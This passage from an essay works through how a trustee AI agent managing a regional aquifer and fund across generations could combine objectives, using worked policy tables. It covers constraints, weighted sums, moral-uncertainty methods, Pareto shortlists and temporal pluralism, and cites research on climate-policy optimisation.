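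Deference is also easier when mistakes are reversible. Zwarthoed reports an argument by the political theorist Ludvig Beckman that today's laws don't legally bind later people, because they can change any law they inherit. They can't restore an empty aquifer, or easily undo the effects of their upbringing. The agent could therefore ask each generation, as it comes of age, what to do with its share of the water, and act on the answer. If generation 2 pumps its share and later regrets it, generation 3 will still have some water to decide about.

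## Combining the objectives

Each objective protects some things and neglects others. An agent that maximises welfare drains the aquifer at any discount rate, and an agent that only guards the aquifer would let generation 1 spend the whole fund. Designers can give one agent several objectives, but they must decide what it does when those objectives conflict. They can turn some objectives into constraints, take a weighted sum of them all, treat them as rival moral theories, or have the agent report the best candidates and leave the choice to people.

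### Constraints first, then a maximum

The simplest combination has the agent discard every plan that breaks a constraint, then choose the remaining plan that scores highest on some objective. Suppose the region's designers require at least 20 units of water at the end, at least 18 thousand dollars a year per person in every generation, and no fall in total wealth from 150 billion dollars, with water priced at 1 billion dollars per unit.

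| Policy | Water left (units) | Lowest consumption (thousand dollars) | Total wealth left (billion dollars) | Passes all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save hard | 0 | 14 | 210 | no |
| Drain and invest | 0 | 20 | 165 | no |
| Pump half | 25 | 19 | 155 | **yes** |
| Keep | 50 | 18 | 155 | **yes** |
| Drain and spend | 0 | 16 | 90 | no |

Pump half gives every generation more to consume than Keep does, so its total welfare is higher at any rate of time preference. Pump half did not rank first under any single objective. It was the best option only under the rule that minimises the largest possible regret about unknown tastes.

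The water floor rules out Drain and invest, which would otherwise pass the other two tests and rank first at all three rates. At zero time preference, choosing Pump half instead reduces welfare as much as cutting every generation's consumption by about 11%. The other two constraints exclude no further options here, but they still protect the fund.

Computer scientists call the standard version of this problem a constrained Markov decision process. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines it as finding the plan $\pi$ that earns the most reward without violating any of $d$ constraints. In the usual notation,

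$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c_i}(\pi)\ge b_i,\qquad V_l(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, l(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $c_i$ is the quantity that constraint $i$ protects, $b_i$ is its minimum, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1.

Constraining only discounted totals is dangerous for a trustee agent because a surplus for one generation can offset a shortfall for another. With a time preference of 1.5%, the weighted average consumption under Drain and spend is $22,600, well above a floor of $18,000, although generation 3 has only $16,000. Designers need a separate constraint for each generation.

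They also need to say how certain the agent must be of meeting it. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses constraints on probabilities, such as a requirement that, with probability at least $\lambda$, one condition holds until another is met. For the region, the agent might have to be 95% sure that the aquifer will hold at least 20 units until a desalination plant can supply everyone.

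The algorithm in that paper starts from a plan that satisfies the constraint and makes only changes that keep it satisfied. As a result, it can stop at a mediocre plan, depending on where it starts. Suppose the region starts with Keep and the agent may change one decision at a time. If it pumps 25 units and lets people spend the proceeds, total wealth falls to about 130 billion dollars, which breaks the wealth rule. If it saves more without pumping, generation 1 falls below 18 thousand dollars. Reaching Pump half requires both changes at once, so the agent stays with Keep.

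### When no plan passes

If the designers raise the income floor from 18 to 20 thousand dollars, no policy passes. Drain and invest meets the new floor but leaves no water, and both policies that leave enough water miss the floor. The agent needs a rule for this situation, and the obvious rules give different answers.

Designers can rank the constraints in advance. If income comes first, the agent picks Drain and invest. If water comes first, only Keep and Pump half remain, and the agent can lower the income floor until one of them passes. *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long, 2007) defines a suitable floor, the highest minimum living standard that the starting stocks make feasible. Among policies that leave 20 units of water, this floor is 19 thousand dollars, so the agent picks Pump half.

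The agent could also choose the option with the smallest breach. Pump half misses the income floor by 5%, Keep misses it by 10%, and Drain and invest misses the water floor by 100%, so the agent would again choose Pump half. But comparing percentages assumes that missing the income floor by 5% is as bad as missing the water floor by 5%, which may be false for drinking water.

A fixed ranking also removes an incentive to demand too high an income floor. If the agent relaxed the water floor whenever the constraints conflicted, people alive now could escape it by demanding an income floor that no water-saving policy can meet. Designers should therefore set the ranking before anyone proposes a plan, and have the agent announce each time it relaxes a constraint.

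### A weighted sum

Instead of ruling plans out, the agent can add up its objectives with weights. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long's mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion, which they published in a journal in 2009, adds the welfare of the worst-off generation to the discounted sum:

$$W=(1-\theta)\sum_t \lambda_t u_t+\theta\min_t u_t,\qquad 0<\theta<1$$

Here $u_t$ is the welfare of generation $t$, $\lambda_t$ is its discount weight, and $\theta$ is the weight on the worst-off. The proposed justification for the mixture is an analogy between humanity and a family line. Like a family, humanity may discount its own future, as a person might, but it also consists of many people, and the poorest have a special claim.

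At zero time preference, Save hard scores 0.22 higher than Drain and invest on total welfare but 0.36 lower on the welfare of the worst-off generation. The agent therefore switches from Save hard to Drain and invest when $\theta$, the weight on the worst-off generation, passes about 0.38. At a time preference of 3%, the agent chooses Drain and spend when $\theta$ is zero and switches to Drain and invest at about 0.13. Setting $\theta$ to 0.4 leads the agent to choose Drain and invest at every rate from zero to 3%, which is useful when experts disagree about the rate.

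The figure of 0.38 applies only to this formula. If designers replace the sum of the three generations' welfare with the average, the switch happens at 0.17, so weights that look equal may have different effects.

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long also applied the criterion to a renewable resource that people both harvest and enjoy for itself, with equal weights and a time preference of 5%. A society that starts with a large stock runs it down for about 120 generations and then holds it steady, 80% above the level that discounting alone would leave. Early generations have over 12% more welfare than under maximin. Later generations have 7.5% more than they would eventually have under discounting, while maximin would give them 9% more. A society that starts with a small stock saves less at first than discounting requires, keeps welfare level for about 18 generations and then lets it grow.

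The direction the mixture pushes depends on which generation is poorest. In the region, it moved the agent away from Save hard, which is hardest on generation 1, and away from Drain and spend, which is hardest on generation 3. Tol (2013), in *Climate policy with Bentham–Rawls preferences*, found the same effect in climate policy. Weight on the worst-off generation makes near-term emissions cuts larger if welfare falls over time, but smaller if welfare never falls, because the worst-off are then people alive now. In that second case, a term added to protect future people may protect the designers' own generation instead.

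Figuieres, Long and Tidball (2016), in *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls’ Just Savings Principle*, proved that, when the stock grows, the gap between the richest and poorest generations is never wider than under discounting alone. In a worked example, they show that a higher $\theta$ leaves the poorest generation better off. But the best plan is generally not consistent over time. In the example, consumption stays level for a while and then rises. An agent that recalculated at the end of the level stretch would no longer count the earlier generations, so it would begin a new level stretch and save less than it had planned. Designers would have to commit the agent to the original plan or accept that the agent will keep revising its plan.

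The mixture still leaves out water. Suppose we add it as a third term, so that the agent, at zero time preference, adds $v$ points of welfare for every unit left in the aquifer. Pump half beats Save hard only if $v$ is above 0.023, and it beats Keep only if $v$ is below 0.015. No value of $v$ meets both conditions, so as $v$ rises the agent jumps from emptying the aquifer to leaving it full. An agent with constraints can choose Pump half. More generally, a weighted sum favours the extremes whenever the compromise scores worse than a half-and-half mixture of them would.

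Another design switches rules depending on how unequal people are. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes the Hooker–Williams function, which for two people uses maximin when their welfare differs by less than a threshold $\Delta$ and adds up their welfare otherwise. With more people, it counts everyone within $\Delta$ of the worst-off as having the lowest welfare, with an adjustment that prevents sudden jumps in the score. In the region, the agent chooses Save hard if $\Delta$ corresponds to less than about a 1.7-fold gap in consumption, and Drain and invest if $\Delta$ is larger. The function ignores gains to anyone else within $\Delta$ of the worst-off, so very different outcomes can tie for best.

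### Objectives as rival moral theories

Designers may disagree about which objective is right, and not only about how much each should count. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what to do in that position. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defended one answer in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*. The agent gives each theory $i$ a credence $p_i$, meaning the probability that it is correct, and picks the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

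$$EC(a)=\sum_i p_i\,CW_i(a)$$

$CW_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of action $a$ according to theory $i$. The method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts such as the weather, but it works only if the theories share a unit, and they usually don't. In the table, the agent gives equal credence to total welfare at zero time preference and to the number of option combinations that each policy leaves. The last two columns differ only in whether the agent uses the number of combinations directly or takes its logarithm to get bits.

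| Policy | Total welfare | Combinations | Bits | Expected score, using combinations | Expected score, using bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save hard | 10.08 | 8 | 3.00 | 9.04 | **6.54** |
| Drain and invest | 9.85 | 6 | 2.58 | 7.93 | 6.22 |
| Pump half | 9.50 | 10 | 3.32 | 9.75 | 6.41 |
| Keep | 9.11 | 12 | 3.58 | **10.56** | 6.35 |
| Drain and spend | 9.06 | 4 | 2.00 | 6.53 | 5.53 |

Keep wins in one column and Save hard in the other, although both option measures rank the five policies identically.

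One repair is to rescale each theory so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. Save hard then wins with 0.75, against 0.59 for Pump half. But the scale now depends on which policies are on the menu. Suppose someone adds a wasteful policy that leaves every generation with 7.4 thousand dollars a year and as few options as Drain and spend does. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches the welfare scale and so shrinks the gaps between the other policies. The Keep policy then scores 0.88 and beats Save hard, so anyone who can add bad policies to the menu can influence the result.

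Heitzig and Potham point out that their scores for attaining goals avoid the problem of units, and that the scores' fixed range keeps someone with unbounded utility from dominating the total. These scores don't help designers compare power with welfare or water.

Strict constraints raise a different problem. If draining an aquifer is infinitely wrong according to one theory, then even 1% credence in that theory outweighs everything else. If the agent's designers treat the wrong as finite instead, a large enough benefit can outweigh it, so the constraint is no longer strict.

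The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested an alternative in 2009, based on work with Ord. In a moral parliament, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. The theories need no common unit, because each delegate only has to know what its own theory prefers. But the winner can depend on the order of the votes. Suppose total welfare has 40 seats, protecting the aquifer has 30, and just savings with an $18,000 threshold has 30. Pump half beats Save hard by 60 to 40, Drain and invest beats Pump half by 70 to 30, and Save hard beats Drain and invest by 40 to 30, because the aquifer's delegates abstain when both options empty it.

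Bostrom's remedy was to have delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. Even a small group then has something to trade. The aquifer delegates, for example, could offer their votes on a choice between two policies they regard as equally bad. It is difficult to predict how such bargaining would end, and designers still have to allocate the seats.

### A shortlist for people to choose from

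An agent can also report all the Pareto-optimal policies instead of choosing one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

This method requires someone to choose the criteria first. If the agent compares the region's policies on total welfare, lowest consumption and water left, it can discard Drain and spend, because Drain and invest does at least as well on all three. If it also counts generation 1's consumption, it can't discard any of the five policies. Adding criteria generally reduces the number of policies the agent can discard.

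Biswas, Osika and colleagues built a climate-policy system called JUSTICE in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Twelve agents each represent a large region of the world. Every simulated year from 2015 to 2300, each agent chooses what share of its emissions to cut and what share of its income to save, in steps of ten percentage points. All the agents receive the same two rewards, one for low global temperature and one for high world output. The researchers drew 100 different pairs of weights, trained policies for each pair, and kept those that no other policy beat on both rewards.

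This left 22 policies. The researchers compared a climate policy, an economic policy and a compromise with the single solution from RICE50+, an established model that maximises one welfare function. The compromise did slightly better than RICE50+ on both rewards, but it still allowed warming of about 3.5°C by 2300. It also had the lowest average inequality in emissions between regions, although no agent received a reward for equality. Biswas and colleagues offer the 22 policies as material for negotiation, without recommending any of them.

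Because the method finds policies by adding up weighted rewards, it may miss a compromise like Pump half. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that linear weights and a reward shared by all regions are simplifications. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the training algorithms can also settle on an inferior policy without any sign that they have done so.

Long lists are hard to use as well. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, note that a list of Pareto-optimal policies is typically large and gives decision-makers little guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs. They start instead from a family of welfare rules:

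$$f(x,p)=\Big(\tfrac1N\sum_i x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $x_i$ is what person or group $i$ gets. At $p=1$ the rule is the plain average, near $p=0$ it becomes the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes maximin. Their algorithm finds a small portfolio of policies such that, whatever value of $p$ someone favours, at least one policy achieves a chosen share of the best possible score. In a health-care example, three policies were enough for a share of 60%.

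When each generation in the region is treated as a group, either Save hard or Drain and invest is the best policy at every value of $p$, with the switch at about −0.6. Drain and invest alone always achieves at least 83% of the best score, so people who disagree about equality could agree on it while giving up only a modest part of that score. But the family of objectives depends only on how consumption is spread among people, so the portfolio has no suitable policy for people who care about the water.

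*GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment for climate-policy search that instead uses fixed weights. In its tests, seven methods each set a world carbon price for seven five-year periods up to 2060. The score penalises warming above 1.5°C (weight 0.40), policy cost (0.30), unequal emissions between regions (0.15) and sharp rises in electricity prices (0.15). The highest possible score is zero. The table shows results from the first of three test settings, where each method had ten runs.

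| Method | Typical best score | Runs that found a policy at or below 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | −0.708 | 10 of 10 |
| Language model proposals, then statistical search | −0.847 | 10 of 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.850 | 0 of 10 |
| Statistical search alone | −0.900 | 10 of 10 |
| Random search | −0.918 | 8 of 10 |
| Language model deciding step by step | −1.045 | 6 of 10 |
| Fixed price schedules | −1.229 | 0 of 10 |

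The methods had different numbers of attempts, from 3 to 24 per run. The reinforcement-learning agent never charged anything for carbon and missed the 2°C target every time, but it outscored a method that found a policy meeting the target in every run. A designer who cared about the target would have to make it a constraint. Zhang and colleagues report each component of the score separately, so users can see why a policy did well.

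Justice often has several defensible but conflicting meanings, so *How to build a campfire?* (2026) argues that stakeholders should deliberate over which to use, and use models to explore the question. This is awkward for a trustee agent because only people alive now can deliberate, and a shortlist that includes Drain and spend offers generation 1 the policy that suits it best. Designers can apply the floors first and let people choose only among the policies that pass, which in the region are Keep and Pump half.

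### Satisfying different people at different times

A series of decisions can satisfy everyone even when a single decision cannot. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, call this temporal pluralism. Their method uses one function to record how well each person has fared so far, another to combine these records into a score, and a filter to select which moments count. The long-term version applies the score only at the end, the periodic version at regular intervals, and the "anytime" version at every step.

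Klassen and colleagues describe an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. It records how often each friend has had their preferred food, checks after every ten meals, and multiplies all the figures together. The product falls sharply if anyone is left out, so the assistant has a reason to vary its choices. It must also remember who has gone without. They don't test the idea, but they cite earlier work that trained agents with a memory to handle some versions of it.

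Friends who take turns can be repaid later, but generation 1 can't be repaid in sixty years. If the region multiplies the consumption of its three generations, the product is 23,800 under Save hard and 19,040 under Drain and invest. Total logarithmic welfare without discounting gives the same ranking, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Taking turns therefore adds nothing to that welfare measure when each generation gets only one turn.

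Taking turns works better within a generation, or between objectives. An agent might protect the aquifer for thirty years and then maximise welfare for thirty. The objective that guards against irreversible losses should come first, since an agent that maximised welfare first would leave no water to protect. Periodic checks also suit the region better than one check at the end, for the same reason that the agent should repeat the wealth test at each handover between generations.

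### Failures that remain

A floor limits the damage from a bad forecast because it doesn't depend on that forecast. If the fund turns out to be worth half of what the agent predicted, "Save hard" leaves 105 billion dollars and an empty aquifer, while "Pump half" leaves 65 billion dollars and 25 units of water. The region has less money under "Pump half", but it can still get through a drought.

Two objectives that rely on the same forecast can both fail when it is wrong. If the agent's model overstates generation 3's consumption by half under every policy, Keep provides 16 thousand dollars instead of the forecast 24 thousand. The agent would wrongly conclude that Keep meets the income floor of 18 thousand, and the welfare score would not reveal the error because it uses the same figures. The wealth test may not reveal it either if the price of water comes from the same model. If two checks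 each miss a bad plan one time in ten, both miss it one time in a hundred when their errors are independent, but as often as one time in ten when they share errors.

In GCAM-Gym, for example, Zhang and colleagues found faults in how their software ran and read the climate simulation. For one policy, it recorded a temperature of −0.66°C in 2060, which became 1.96°C when they switched off a faulty checking step. The score, the 2°C test and the list of undominated policies all depend on temperature, so the same error could affect all three, and impossible negative temperatures did enter the list. The faults also leave the ranking of the seven methods uncertain. Recalculating the final scores would not settle it, because the false readings had already influenced which policies some methods tried next.

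Maximising within constraints also pushes the agent to the limit of what they allow. If the region could pump any amount, the agent would take 30 of the 50 units and stop exactly at the floor. Any error in measuring the aquifer could then put the region below the floor. The optimiser's curse makes such errors more likely in the plans the agent picks. The floor therefore has to include a safety margin, since the agent will use all the water the floor permits.

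Combining the objectives still requires value judgements, because someone has to choose the thresholds. Pump half wins at every discount rate, but only if the water floor is at most 25 units, the income floor at most 19 thousand dollars and the price of water at most 1.2 billion dollars per unit. With a water floor of 26 units or a price of 1.3 billion dollars, only Keep passes. Experts who disagree about time preference don't need to settle that question, but they do have to agree on these three numbers. The agent can report how far each number could move before its recommendation changed, as it can with the break-even price of water.
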